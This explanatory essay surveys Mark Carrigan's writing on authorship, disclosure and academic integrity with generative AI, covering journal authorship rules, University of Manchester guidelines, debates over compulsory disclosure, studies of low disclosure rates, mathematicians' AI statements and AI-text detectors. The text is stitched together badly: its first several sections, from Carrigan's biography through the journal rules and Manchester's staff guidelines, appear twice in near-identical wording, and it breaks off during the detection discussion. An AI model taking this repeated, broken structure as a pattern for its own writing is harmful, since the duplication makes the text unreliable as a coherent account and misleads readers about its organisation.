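# Mark Carrigan on authorship, disclosure and academic integrity with generative AI

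## Carrigan's work and the rules he is responding to

Mark Carrigan is a digital sociologist at the University of Manchester, which is to say that he studies how people live and work with digital technology. Much of his recent writing is about large language models (LLMs): systems trained on large amounts of text that produce writing in answer to instructions. ChatGPT, which the company OpenAI released in November 2022, is the best known of them. Carrigan's own regular tool is Claude, from the company Anthropic. In a passage he wrote in July 2024 and published the following April, in *How the GAI Assessment Debate Has Led Us in the Wrong Direction* (2025), he reported using it daily for well over a year, partly in order to find uses that other academics might want. ("GAI" is generative AI, the wider family of systems that produce text, images and other material.)

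Carrigan has joined a debate about honesty in academic work now that a machine can write it. Journals had rules on authorship and universities had rules on plagiarism long before 2022, but they wrote those rules assuming that the words in an article or essay came from some person. Both have since added rules about AI, and Carrigan's arguments are hard to follow without knowing them.

Carrigan's position at Manchester has changed while he has been writing on the subject. In May 2024, the announcement of his first book on AI, *Generative AI for Academics*, described him as a Lecturer in Education. *Mark Carrigan*, a later profile on the digital humanities training site DARIAH-Campus, gives his title as Senior Lecturer and lists him as director of a master's programme in digital technologies, communication and education. The University of Manchester's undated profile adds that he is an AI Fellow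 at its Institute for Teaching and Learning. On 29 June 2026, Devine (2026), the dean of the Faculty of Humanities, announced in *Message from the Vice-President and Dean* that Carrigan would become Associate Dean for Teaching, Learning and Student Experience (Digital Education) from 1 August. He remains a Senior Lecturer. In *About Me*, Carrigan ties the new role to his research, saying it means his ideas on assessment are "continually tested against the practical work of real world implementation".

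Carrigan published nearly all his work on AI and student assessment before August 2026, while he was a teacher and programme director commenting on university policy. He now helps carry out that policy.

Carrigan trained as a philosopher and sociologist, and he draws heavily on the work of the sociologist Margaret Archer, whose literary executor he is. One of Archer's central ideas was reflexivity, roughly the inner deliberation through which people work out what to do in their circumstances. Carrigan often uses the term in his writing on AI, and the idea helps explain why he tends to start with a tired academic deciding whether to ask Claude for a paragraph rather than with publishers' rules.

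### The main texts

Carrigan writes books, but much of what he has said about authorship and integrity is on his blog. The list below gives the most relevant texts in order of publication.

- *Generative AI for Academics* (Sage, 2024) is a practical guide for scholars. It covers four kinds of work (thinking, collaborating, communicating and engaging with audiences online) and recommends LLMs as an aid to scholarly thought while warning against over-reliance.
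- The blog posts of April 2025 come from a second book, *How to Enjoy Writing*, which Carrigan abandoned when the draft was about 80% complete. He announced the decision on 14 April in *How to enjoy writing in spite of the lure of generative AI* (2025), with a list of 35 posts made from the draft (one title appears twice). Besides the post on assessment already mentioned, two of them bear directly on integrity. *The Ethical Grey Areas of Machine Writing in Higher Education* is about how academics use LLMs in practice and whether anyone could tell. *We urgently need to talk about the temptations of LLMs for academics* describes an occasion when he nearly let Claude fill a gap in a co-authored article.
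- *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes* (2026), posted on 27 May 2026, is a reply to a paper on whether telling students the rules about AI does any good.
- *The three structural trends shaping the AI crisis in higher education* (2026), posted a day later, looks at the forces behind the problem, among them the spread of AI into everyday software and the shaky finances of the companies that sell it.
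- *AI in higher education is going to get worse before it gets better* (2026), from 19 June 2026, reproduces part of an internal Manchester post about the university's new policy on AI in teaching and learning.
- *The AI Crisis in Higher Education: A Strategic Proposal* (2026) is a short open-access book on how universities should respond.

The 2026 book was out by 2 October, when Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, reviewed it briefly in *The AI Crisis in Higher Education* and gave its length as 63 pages. Downes noted its warning that universities could come to depend on AI suppliers who then raise their prices, and its complaint that universities lack the institutional capacity to respond to change. In *Join us for the launch of 'The AI Crisis in Higher Education'*, the University of Manchester's library presented the book as an open educational resource, meaning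 teaching material that anyone may use free of charge. *The AI crisis in universities … and what we might do about it*, Education Technology Society's podcast interview with Carrigan about the book, describes many of the problems as a crisis in trust.

The earlier book was mostly well received. In August 2025 Carrigan shared an extract from a review on his blog, under the title *A review essay on Generative AI for Academics* (2025). The reviewer agreed with his enthusiasm "on an abstract level" but could not get the same value out of conversations with these systems. The reviewer also worried that academics without permanent posts might soon have no choice about using them.

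The April 2025 posts need care as evidence of what Carrigan thinks. Their publication dates can mislead. He wrote the post on assessment earlier, when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were new, and predicted in it that better models would arrive before anyone read the book. The wording is also not always entirely his. When he released the posts, Carrigan explained that Claude had copy-edited the extracts, condensed some of them, chosen some of the titles and supplied a few bridging sentences. Nor does he present everything in them as a settled view. He calls his blog "the notepad for my ideas", and in the post on temptation he says he is raising his largest questions, about what scholarship becomes when readers can no longer assume a human author, without taking a stance on the answers.

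### What journals ask of scholars

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, journals had to decide whether it could be an author. *Nature* decided in January 2023 that it could not. Beetham's *On language, language models and writing* quotes the editorial's reason, which was that authorship "carries with it accountability for the work", something no AI tool can accept. By this standard, a model could not be an author even if it wrote every sentence of an article and wrote it well, because nobody could hold it to account for false statements.

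The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, took the same position when it revised them in 2023. Under its definition, an author must contribute substantially to the research, help draft the article or critically revise it, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the work. Chatbots do not qualify because they cannot be responsible for accuracy, integrity and originality. The committee also told journals to require authors to disclose, in both the cover letter and the submitted work, how they used AI.

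Under rules of this kind, a scholar who writes with an LLM must answer for everything in the article, including what the LLM produced, and must tell the editors how she used it. The first requirement has wide support. *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, a letter from the Oxford Internet Institute, also says that LLMs are not authors and that researchers who use their text remain responsible for every claim in it.

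*Nature*'s rule that an LLM can't be an author leaves open how much of the writing a human author must do. In *Authorship without writing*, Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) compare some uses of LLMs to senior authorship, where a scientist directs a project and approves the paper but may draft little of it. They argue that under the criteria many fields already accept, a person could, in the right conditions, legitimately be the author of a paper drafted entirely by an LLM. If that seems wrong, they think the criteria need fundamental revision. Their argument is compatible with *Nature*'s rule, since the accountable author is still a person.

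Disclosure is the less settled of the two duties. A disclosure can be very short. For example, Hurshman and colleagues stated that ChatGPT had helped them format one box in their manuscript and that they had used AI for nothing else. Knowing what to report is harder. According to *New publication guidelines and AI disclosure*, from the Southern African Regional Universities Association (SARUA), publishers' early guidelines differed widely and left many authors unsure when and how to disclose. Several large publishers have since updated theirs. *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure*, a July 2026 guest post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, still describes norms as inconsistent. It cites a 2026 survey in which most researchers used AI somewhere in their work and around a third said they had never disclosed it when publishing. That figure doesn't show how many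 broke a rule, because publishers set different thresholds for disclosure and some uses fall below them. Duckett (2026) also warns, in *Can we use AI for academic writing?*, a *Times Higher Education* guide for researchers, that declarations do not always reflect what the author did with the AI.

Carrigan was asking for shared norms before most of this. In December 2024 he told a reporter that the profession needed "clear professional norms around how we use these tools", in remarks he reposted as *Interview with Inside Higher Education about AI text books* (2024). He feared that without such norms human scholarship would retreat into elite institutions while financial pressure automated the rest of the sector. He was calling for norms about use in general, and disclosure to journals would be only one part of them.

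Universities add their own rules, such as the University of Manchester's *Guidelines* for staff and students, in force since 14 February 2025 and last edited on 21 April 2026. Under these, the corresponding author, who deals with the journal, is ultimately responsible for a publication's accuracy, balance and transparency. Authors may use AI to review literature or improve their style, but must follow the publisher's rules and declare "any significant use" in preparing the manuscript. Using AI "simply to boost personal productivity" does not count as significant. I suspect reasonable colleagues could disagree about whether having Claude tidy up a paragraph to save time counts as significant use.

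## Carrigan's work and the rules he is responding to

Mark Carrigan is a digital sociologist at the University of Manchester, which is to say that he studies how people live and work with digital technology. Much of his recent writing is about large language models (LLMs): systems trained on large amounts of text that produce writing in answer to instructions. ChatGPT, which the company OpenAI released in November 2022, is the best known of them. Carrigan's own regular tool is Claude, from the company Anthropic. In a passage he wrote in July 2024 and published the following April, in *How the GAI Assessment Debate Has Led Us in the Wrong Direction* (2025), he reported using it daily for well over a year, partly in order to find uses that other academics might want. ("GAI" is generative AI, the wider family of systems that produce text, images and other material.)

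Carrigan has joined a debate about honesty in academic work now that AI can write it. Journals had rules on authorship and universities had rules on plagiarism long before 2022, but both assumed that the words in an article or essay came from some person. They have since added rules about AI, and Carrigan's arguments are hard to follow without knowing those rules.

Carrigan's position at Manchester has changed while he has been writing on the subject. The May 2024 announcement of his first book on AI, *Generative AI for Academics*, gave his title as Lecturer in Education. *Mark Carrigan*, a later profile on the digital humanities training site DARIAH-Campus, lists him as Senior Lecturer and director of a master's programme in digital technologies, communication and education. The University of Manchester's undated profile adds that he is an AI Fellow at its Institute for Teaching and Learning.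 On 29 June 2026, Devine (2026), the dean of the Faculty of Humanities, announced in *Message from the Vice-President and Dean* that Carrigan would take a more senior post from 1 August, as Associate Dean for Teaching, Learning and Student Experience (Digital Education). He remains a Senior Lecturer. In *About Me*, Carrigan connects the new role to his research, writing that it means his ideas on assessment are "continually tested against the practical work of real world implementation".

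Carrigan wrote his blog posts of 2025 and early summer 2026 before the appointment took effect, when he was a teacher and sometime programme director commenting on university policy. He now helps carry out that policy, so the dates matter a little when reading the posts.

Carrigan trained as a philosopher and sociologist, and he draws heavily on the sociologist Margaret Archer, whose literary executor he is. One of Archer's central ideas was reflexivity, roughly the inner deliberation through which people work out what to do in their circumstances. Carrigan often uses the term in his writing on AI, and the idea helps explain why he tends to start with a tired academic deciding whether to ask Claude for a paragraph, and discusses the rules later.

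### The main texts

Carrigan writes books, but much of his work on authorship and integrity is on his blog. The most important texts appear below in order of publication.

- *Generative AI for Academics* (Sage, 2024) is a practical guide for scholars. It covers four kinds of work (thinking, collaborating, communicating and engaging with audiences online) and recommends LLMs as an aid to scholarly thought while warning against over-reliance.
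- The blog posts of April 2025 come from a second book, *How to Enjoy Writing*, which Carrigan abandoned when the draft was about 80% complete. He announced the decision on 14 April in *How to enjoy writing in spite of the lure of generative AI* (2025), with a list of 35 posts made from the draft (one title appears twice). Besides the post on assessment already mentioned, two of them bear directly on integrity. *The Ethical Grey Areas of Machine Writing in Higher Education* is about how academics use LLMs in practice and whether anyone could tell. *We urgently need to talk about the temptations of LLMs for academics* describes an occasion when he nearly let Claude fill a gap in a co-authored article.
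- *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes* (2026), posted on 27 May 2026, is a reply to a paper on whether telling students the rules about AI does any good.
- *The three structural trends shaping the AI crisis in higher education* (2026), posted a day later, looks at the forces behind the problem, among them the spread of AI into everyday software and the shaky finances of the companies that sell it.
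- *AI in higher education is going to get worse before it gets better* (2026), from 19 June 2026, reproduces part of an internal Manchester post about the university's new policy on AI in teaching and learning.
- *The AI Crisis in Higher Education: A Strategic Proposal* (2026) is a short open-access book on how universities should respond.

The 2026 book was out by 2 October, when Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, briefly reviewed it in *The AI Crisis in Higher Education* and gave its length as 63 pages. He highlighted its warning that universities could come to depend on AI suppliers who then raise their prices, and its complaint that universities lack the institutional capacity to respond to change. In the University of Manchester's *Join us for the launch of 'The AI Crisis in Higher Education'*, the university library presented the book as an open educational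 resource, meaning teaching material that anyone may use free of charge. In Education Technology Society's podcast interview with Carrigan, *The AI crisis in universities … and what we might do about it*, the hosts introduced many of the problems as a crisis in trust.

In August 2025 Carrigan shared on his blog an extract from a review of his earlier book, under the title *A review essay on Generative AI for Academics* (2025). The reviewer agreed with his enthusiasm "on an abstract level" but could not get the same value out of conversations with generative AI systems, and worried that academics without permanent posts might soon have no choice about using them.

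The April 2025 posts need some care as evidence of what Carrigan thinks. Their publication dates can mislead. He wrote the post on assessment when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were new, and predicted in it that better models would arrive before anyone read the book. The wording also isn't always entirely his. When he released the posts, he explained that Claude had copy-edited the extracts, condensed some of them, chosen some of the titles and supplied a few bridging sentences. And he does not present everything in them as a settled view. He calls his blog "the notepad for my ideas", and in the post on temptation he says he is raising his largest questions, about what scholarship becomes when readers can no longer assume a human author, without taking a stance on the answers.

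### What journals ask of scholars

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, journals had to decide whether it could be an author. *Nature* decided in January 2023 that it could not. The editorial's reason, which Beetham quotes in *On language, language models and writing*, was that "any attribution of authorship carries with it accountability for the work", and that AI tools cannot take on that responsibility. By this reasoning, a model cannot be an author however well it writes or however much of the article it drafts, because nobody can hold it to account if a sentence turns out to be false.

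The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, took the same position when it revised them in 2023. An author must meet all four of its conditions: contribute substantially to the research, help draft the article or critically revise it, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the work. Chatbots cannot be authors because they cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The committee also told journals to require authors to disclose how they used AI, both in the covering letter and in the submitted work.

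Under rules of this kind, a scholar who writes with an LLM must answer for everything in the article, including what the machine produced, and must tell the editors how she used it. *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, a published letter from the Oxford Internet Institute, also argues that LLMs are not authors and that researchers who use their text remain responsible for every claim in it.

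*Nature*'s rule excludes LLMs as authors but doesn't settle how much of the writing a human author must do. In *Authorship without writing*, Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) compare some uses of LLMs to senior authorship, in which a scientist directs a project and approves the paper but may draft little of it. They argue that, under the criteria many fields already accept, someone could legitimately be the author of a paper whose complete draft came from an LLM, given the right conditions. If that seems wrong, they think the criteria need fundamental revision. Their argument is consistent with *Nature*'s rule, since the accountable author is still a person.

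Disclosure is the less settled of the two duties. A disclosure can be very short, but it can be hard to know what to report. Hurshman and colleagues stated that ChatGPT had helped them format one box in their manuscript and that they had used AI for nothing else. Publishers' early guidelines differed widely and left many authors unsure when and how to disclose, according to *New publication guidelines and AI disclosure* from the Southern African Regional Universities Association (SARUA). Some large publishers have since updated theirs, but norms are still inconsistent, according to *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure*, a July 2026 guest post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen. The post cites a 2026 survey in which most researchers used AI somewhere in their work and around a third said they had never disclosed it when publishing. That figure doesn't show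 how many broke a rule, because publishers differ on which uses authors must disclose, and some uses don't require disclosure. Duckett (2026) also warns, in the *Times Higher Education* guide for researchers *Can we use AI for academic writing?*, that declarations do not always reflect what the author did with the AI.

Carrigan was asking for shared norms before most of this. In December 2024 he told a reporter, in remarks he reposted as *Interview with Inside Higher Education about AI text books* (2024), that the profession needed "clear professional norms around how we use these tools". He feared that without them human scholarship would retreat into elite institutions while financial pressure led the rest of the sector to automate. He was calling for norms about use in general, and disclosure to journals would be only one part of them.

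Universities also have their own rules. The University of Manchester's *Guidelines* for staff and students have been in force since 14 February 2025 and were last edited on 21 April 2026. Under them, the corresponding author, who deals with the journal, is ultimately responsible for a publication's accuracy, balance and transparency. Authors may use AI to review literature or improve their style, but must follow the publisher's rules and declare "any significant use" in preparing the manuscript. Using AI "simply to boost personal productivity" does not count as significant. Colleagues could reasonably disagree about whether an author who was short of time and had Claude tidy up a paragraph must declare it.

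### What Manchester asks of students

The same guidelines start from the older expectation that students' assessed work should be their own and should honestly represent what they understand. Students should also declare any generative AI they used in preparing the work and explain what they used it for. Manchester gives AI output the same status as work by another person, so a student who draws on it has to cite and acknowledge it. Submitting AI-generated work as one's own is plagiarism, and so is using it to misrepresent one's understanding. The university handles both under its Academic Malpractice Procedure.

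Students may use AI tools to proofread for grammar and spelling, provided that this does not substantively change the content or meaning and stays within what the particular assessment allows. The university regards software that estimates whether AI wrote a text as "unreliable and biased", and does not accept its output as evidence of malpractice. A separate policy on AI in teaching and learning sets the framework for individual assessments.

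The wording is stricter for students, who should declare any use of AI in an assessment, than for staff, who must declare significant use in a publication. Read literally, the student rule covers even the spelling correction that the guidelines permit. The University of Manchester concedes that software makers now build AI into common tools in ways users may not notice, which makes it unclear what needs declaring. It leaves that decision to individuals, who must take all reasonable steps to apply the principles, and asks everyone to keep detailed records of their AI use. The guidelines end with their own disclosure as an example: the drafters used Microsoft Copilot to search for existing guidelines and summarise texts, and included nothing it had generated.

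### Authorship, credit and integrity

People arguing about these rules often confuse authorship, credit and integrity. For journals, an author is someone who answers for a text, so if a reference turns out not to exist, the author has to explain it. Credit is recognition, which people regularly receive without being authors, as when a scholar thanks a colleague for comments on a draft. Integrity means that the people who put their names to a text present it honestly.

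Suppose a historian lets an LLM draft half an article, checks every line, and doesn't tell readers. She is still answerable for the article, so it meets the accountability test, but she may well have misled her readers. A note describing the drafting would mostly remove that worry, though someone might still ask whether she deserves credit for prose she did not write.

Carrigan (2024), in *The urgent need to understand scholarship as a process*, recalled the early "agonising" over whether academics should treat their use of generative AI as co-authorship or as the citation of an outside source. He thought these questions were not trivial, but he objected to the fixation on outputs behind them. Co-authorship would make the system answerable for the work, which *Nature* ruled out. Manchester's rule for students instead treats the system as a source.

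Disclosure alone is not enough for student work, because an examiner wants to know what the student can do, whereas a journal editor wants to know whether an article is sound and who takes responsibility for it. If a student declares that an LLM wrote her entire essay, she has been honest, but the examiner has no work of hers to assess.

Carrigan's writing bears on three questions that the rules leave open: what scholars owe their readers when they write with an LLM, whether universities can police students' use of LLMs by detecting and prohibiting it, and what student declarations or changes to assessments can achieve.

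## Authorship and disclosure in scholars' own writing

Journals ask scholars to take responsibility for their articles and disclose how they used LLMs. Carrigan starts earlier, with what a scholar wants the LLM to do. In *Generative AI for Academics* (2024), he advised readers to think "with GenAI rather than using it as a substitute for thought". Glessmer, who blogs about oceanography and university teaching, highlighted this line in *Currently reading “Generative AI for Academics” by Carrigan (2024)*, a set of notes on the book.

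Carrigan prefers to treat generative AI as a partner in discussion rather than a tool for getting a job out of the way, because explaining an argument to it can expose gaps. For example, a sociologist with half an argument might explain it to Claude to test whether it holds together. A vague explanation gets a vague reply, so she has to say more exactly what she means, and she may notice a missing step. If she had asked Claude for 500 words on the subject instead, she still wouldn't know whether she had an argument.

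In an example that is harder to classify, Glessmer reports that Carrigan has used AI for a first draft of slides summarising his own presentations, but only for work he has talked about a lot. He won't do it for new work, because "this feels like it would be substituting the system's voice for my own". AI would write the summary in either case. The difference is whether he has already done the thinking, which only he knows. The distinction is therefore useful advice for a scholar but not much help to an editor, who can't tell from the finished text which kind of use produced it.

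Late in writing the book, Carrigan reflected that he might have felt differently about the ethics of generative AI if he had thought hard about them before he started using it. Near the end of the book, he asked readers to decide for themselves whether they would feel cheated, and whether they would be less inclined to cite it, if they learned that a machine had written the whole thing.

### Machine writing and the writer

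Carrigan's first worry was about the quantity of research. In March 2023, he set the ethical questions aside and warned that academics would treat ChatGPT as an efficiency tool, which would make research output grow even faster and lead people to doubt its value (Carrigan, 2023, *Generative AI and the unceasing acceleration of academic writing*).

By April 2025 Carrigan was more concerned with what happens to the person writing. In *Generative AI and the Anxieties of Academic Writing*, Carrigan (2025) argued that academics are most tempted to outsource the parts of writing they struggle with. Someone who sees machine writing purely as a means to an end will ask for a section to fill a blank, and is unlikely to think much about her readers. He also worried that writers would lose inspiration. He quoted the philosopher Gillian Rose, who thought that what appears on the page can come from regions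 beyond the writer's control. He suspected that writers who use these systems only to extend their control will lose access to those regions.

Carrigan himself was tempted to have Claude write part of a co-authored article. He was short of sleep and close to the deadline, and wanted to include a topic that mattered more to him than to his co-author. The ideas were already in notes on his blog. He had earlier given Claude samples of his writing, had it describe his style in bullet points and used the descriptions to refine a prompt, so he was fairly confident that nobody would notice a passage by Claude. In the end he couldn't do it. He thought that if he gave in once, he would do it again in similar situations, and over time would come to rely on Claude for writing that had once been merely challenging.

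That decision had little to do with the article's readers. Carrigan thought it involved formal questions of research ethics and integrity but also, more fundamentally, a writer's relationship to the work. He was uncomfortable even with declaring the passage, which "would have felt like an abdication of my authoriality". A passage that only he could identify was "a different prospect", and it tempted him. An editor would probably object first that an undeclared passage misleads people, but Carrigan's argument against it would still apply if nobody else read the article.

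In the same post, he called the assumption that people write academic books and articles "so axiomatic" that it is difficult to think through what producing knowledge looks like without it. He wanted empirical research on how academics use machine writing and what this does to knowledge. His own aim was to raise the questions.

Paul Graham Raven, a science fiction writer who has done doctoral research, didn't find the consequences hard to imagine. In *help us elaborate upon what we are trying to say*, posted on his blog Velcro City on Good Friday 2025, he suggested that an internet search would show them. He thought Carrigan too ready to assume that colleagues enjoy writing as much as he does. Most of Raven's doctoral cohort had found it difficult, and people in the engineering department where he spent much of his time saw it as an unpleasant obstacle to the real work. Academics had long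 avoided the difficulty by using paper mills, which produce articles for sale, or by passing the writing to postdocs and research assistants. Raven allowed that scholars might use LLMs to support their writing without replacing it. But he thought this would require a complete change in academic incentives and a widespread belief that the difficulty is what makes writing worthwhile, and he didn't expect either soon.

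Raven was also staggered that Carrigan had taken so long to consider the conditions of academic work, which is a little unfair given the 2023 post. Raven's main objection is stronger, and Carrigan's near miss rather supports it. Carrigan loves writing and had thought about these systems for years, yet only his own resolve stopped him. Colleagues who dislike writing, or who need one more publication to keep a job, have less reason to resist. No reply from Carrigan appears under Raven's post.

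### Disclosure, credit and the "strange collaboration"

Carrigan told a reporter in December 2024 that he wanted clear professional norms, but his posts on temptation and on the grey areas of machine writing give no general rule for when a scholar should disclose the use of AI. He came nearest when he observed that substituting machine writing entirely for your own, under your own name, "would strike most as problematic". This describes how most people would react, and he went straight on to argue that practice is seldom so clear. A model needs a lot of direction before it produces anything a specialist can use, he argued, so it is hard to separate the academic's contribution from the machine's. He quoted a writer named Atwell, who asked how using these systems differs from drawing on the internet, research papers and colleagues' advice. The comparison may support disclosure more than it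 weakens the case for it, since scholars cite the papers they use and often thank the colleagues who help them.

He was more definite about what happens when nobody can check whether an author used AI. If an editor suspects an author, the author can deny it but can't prove it, even if innocent. Carrigan imagined academics running rivals' articles through unreliable detectors late at night. He feared that suspicion would fall especially on scholars who don't fit the usual picture of an academic, whose colleagues might attribute an unusually long or good publication list to AI.

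Carrigan's own practice partly shows his views. In his note on Claude's part in the April 2025 posts, he names the system and the kinds of work it did, but does not identify which sentences it wrote. He had earlier left open whether to credit AI as a co-author or as a source. In the temptation post, he stressed that the missing passage would have expressed his own ideas. This made it more tempting to have a machine write the passage, but evidently did not make him comfortable with being its author.

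In a post on the assessment debate, written in July 2024 and published in April 2025, Carrigan said that "it might be prudent to keep this strange collaboration to yourself". The paragraph is about how hard a daily user finds it to explain to colleagues what these systems can do, though out of context the remark sounds like advice to deceive editors. His reason for keeping quiet is that no profession has agreed on which uses are appropriate. He adds that many employers would prefer staff not to use the systems at all, but have little means of enforcing this when people work from home on their own devices. Five months later he was asking for the norms that might end this predicament. It tends to prolong itself, because if everyone keeps quiet, colleagues never learn how common the practice is and have little to build a consensus on.

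### Whether disclosure should be compulsory

In January 2026 Anwar, a research consultant and editor, argued on The Scholarly Kitchen that researchers who let an LLM draft much of an article and don't clearly disclose it are engaging in a new form of ghost authorship. In the older form, someone (often a paid writer) contributes substantially to an article and gets no credit. An editor who discovers a human ghost author can add them to the article but can't add an LLM, so Anwar relies on disclosure instead.

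Anwar thinks authors generally don't need to disclose using an LLM to correct grammar or rephrase a sentence for clarity. They may use one to generate a whole section, or a complete draft from notes, only if they verify the text and fully disclose what the LLM did. He rules out using AI to generate research data or fabricate results. In Carrigan's missing passage, Claude would have turned blog notes into part of an article. Anwar would have accepted this with a full statement, but Carrigan felt that openly declaring machine writing would be an abdication.

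Anwar thinks undisclosed drafting leaves a gap in responsibility and a gap in transparency. The first is doubtful because, as Anwar himself says, the human author answers for the whole article whether or not she mentions the LLM. The second is more convincing, because readers who take machine text for a colleague's reasoning are mistaken about where the ideas came from and how much effort went into them. To correct this, Anwar wants authors to publish their prompts and state roughly how much of each section an LLM drafted.

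In *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025) seem at first to take the opposite side. Several of them had previously argued for compulsory disclosure but changed their minds. They define writing assistance as revising existing text to improve its grammar, style and readability, and they consider each of the usual arguments for disclosing it.

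One argument for disclosure is that researchers shouldn't take credit for a machine's work. Hosseini and colleagues reply that word processors and dictionaries are indispensable too, and nobody acknowledges them. Another is that disclosure lets readers judge the text. Hosseini and colleagues argue that an author would then have to report which sentences the system changed and with what prompts, which is so laborious that most will write a single vague line. The last is that editors need to check whether authors have followed the rules, but Hosseini and colleagues know of no journal that bans this kind of help. They also fear that reviewers who see a disclosure will guess that the author's first language isn't English and judge the work more harshly. They propose an optional checkbox on the submission form, with the answer hidden until after publication.

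Hosseini and colleagues think the case is different when an LLM writes new sentences, because it draws on published text and obscures whose ideas it is using. They and Anwar both see a problem when a model composes the argument, and neither would require an author to report a corrected comma. They disagree more about whether reviewers should see the disclosure.

Hosseini and colleagues are too confident about the line between revising and writing. Their suggested options for the checkbox include summarising content and finding examples to help readers understand, both of which can add new material to an article. They also argue that a disclosure rule is superfluous if nobody can enforce it, since editors can't always detect machine text. The same reasoning would let authors keep quiet about a machine-written section, which Hosseini and colleagues don't want, because editors can't always detect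 that either.

Researchers seem to distinguish between editing with AI and drafting with it. A commenter on Anwar's post cited a 2025 *Nature* survey of more than 5,000 researchers, in which 90% thought it acceptable to edit an article with generative AI and 28% had done so. 65% thought it acceptable to write a first draft with AI, and 8% had done so. Most of those who accepted AI drafting thought authors should disclose it.

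### How many scholars disclose

Very few scholars disclosed their use of AI up to early 2025. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) looked at 5,114 leading journals, of which about 70% had a policy on authors' use of AI, nearly always one that required disclosure. He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Only 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing assistance. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. Even then, they estimated that 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

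The policies don't appear to have slowed the growth of AI writing, which was about the same in journals with and without them. They may not have increased disclosure much either. Two thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use were in journals with a policy, close to those journals' share of the total, though 76 is a small number to draw conclusions from.

The gap is real, but the 40-to-1 ratio is rough. He and Bu's method estimates AI use across a group of papers and can't show that any one author used it. It may misclassify formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, as machine writing. It also can't separate polishing from drafting, so it doesn't show how many authors who didn't disclose AI use broke a rule. Some disclosures may be missing because He and Bu counted those in the methods and acknowledgments sections, while some journals ask for a statement just before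 the references or in the covering letter. They also didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, so some papers may be older than the rule.

Other counts of AI disclosure are also low. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites a review of over 2,000 medical education articles, about 2.5% of which carried a disclosure. It also cites a 2024 survey of 816 researchers, 81% of whom had used AI somewhere in their research.

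He and Bu suggested that authors may not disclose using AI because they fear how editors and reviewers would react, because the rules are unclear, or because they know little about the rules. They didn't test any of these explanations, but Times Higher Education reported the study in February 2026 under a headline that began *Fear of stigma blamed*. Avi Staiman, who trains researchers to use AI responsibly, put fear first when he listed the reasons on The Scholarly Kitchen in January 2026. A single hostile reviewer can get a submission rejected, and he found that researchers trust their own judgement about AI but not their peers'. He based this on what researchers had told him, not on a survey. He also owns an author-services company, which gets a growing number of requests to remove the traces of AI from manuscripts.

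Their fear has some basis. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged employees who used AI as less competent and less motivated than those who got help from other people. But some authors may leave out some of their AI use without meaning to deceive. Ahmetoglu and colleagues also cite a study in which people who had worked on a writing task with AI often couldn't say a week later which ideas and sentences had been theirs.

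If unclear rules and poor memory are part of the problem, a better form might help. Ahmetoglu and colleagues built one that drafts a disclosure statement after authors answer questions about each stage of their work. The 31 academics who tried it produced longer and more complete statements and were no less comfortable about disclosing. The trial offers little evidence of how a reviewer would treat them afterwards. Hiding disclosures until publication, as Hosseini and colleagues suggest, would deal more directly with the fear of how reviewers will react.

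### Mathematics

Mathematicians disclose AI use far more often. Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that authors acknowledged AI in 4% of new mathematics preprints in April 2026. By August the figure was 25%, and in 6% the authors wrote that AI had contributed substantially to the research.

These figures aren't directly comparable with He and Bu's because they are more than a year newer and cover more than writing prose. They also include AI used to search for proofs or write code, which is why Martin, who tracks AI in mathematics preprints, counts disclosed use of any kind separately from disclosed help with the writing. Some of the rise must also come from mathematicians using AI more, rather than being more open about it.

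Still, mathematicians have been arguing about the norm in public. On the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lance Fortnow proposed that a researcher who solves a problem with a publicly released model should disclose the model's role but need not list its makers as authors. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans, and Sloman reported in Scientific American that the International Mathematical Union planned to endorse it. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) checked every new preprint in two fields for an AI statement during a week in September, and set out to write politely to some of the authors about their responsibility to report their methods.

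In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed disclosure of AI use. In his own two-sentence disclosure, he names the model, lists what he used it for, down to reminding him of words he could recall only by their definitions, and states that humans did all the writing. Its brevity is a fair answer to the complaint that detailed disclosure is too much trouble, at least for a short essay.

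Mathematicians may also risk less by disclosing. Others can check a proof regardless of who found it, so admitting that a model supplied a step needn't make them doubt the result. In social theory, Carrigan's field, much of the argument is in the prose, so readers who are told that Claude wrote a passage may wonder how much of the thinking was the scholar's.

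## Detection, prohibition and the search for AI-proof assignments

Carrigan makes his fullest argument about student cheating in a July 2024 post on the assessment debate. He says that universities reacted to ChatGPT by worrying about finished essays, when they should have been thinking about how students produce them.

### The "great assessment panic"

Universities soon saw that students could submit ChatGPT's prose as their own, and concluded that they urgently needed a way to detect machine-written essays. In *Generative AI for Academics*, Carrigan calls this the "great assessment panic". He traces it to the same fixation on outputs that he found in the debate about AI and co-authorship.

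Carrigan argued that detection tools can't settle who wrote a text. They pick up patterns statistically associated with LLMs, but the same patterns may come from someone writing in a second or third language. A false positive (a human-written text that the tool marks as machine-written) can lead a university to accuse an innocent student, and he wanted universities to weigh that harm against the harm of letting some cheats through. He also noted that one major detection company had begun asking students to record their writing process, which he took as a tacit admission of the tools' limits. That inference is weak, since a company can sell a second product and still believe the first one works.

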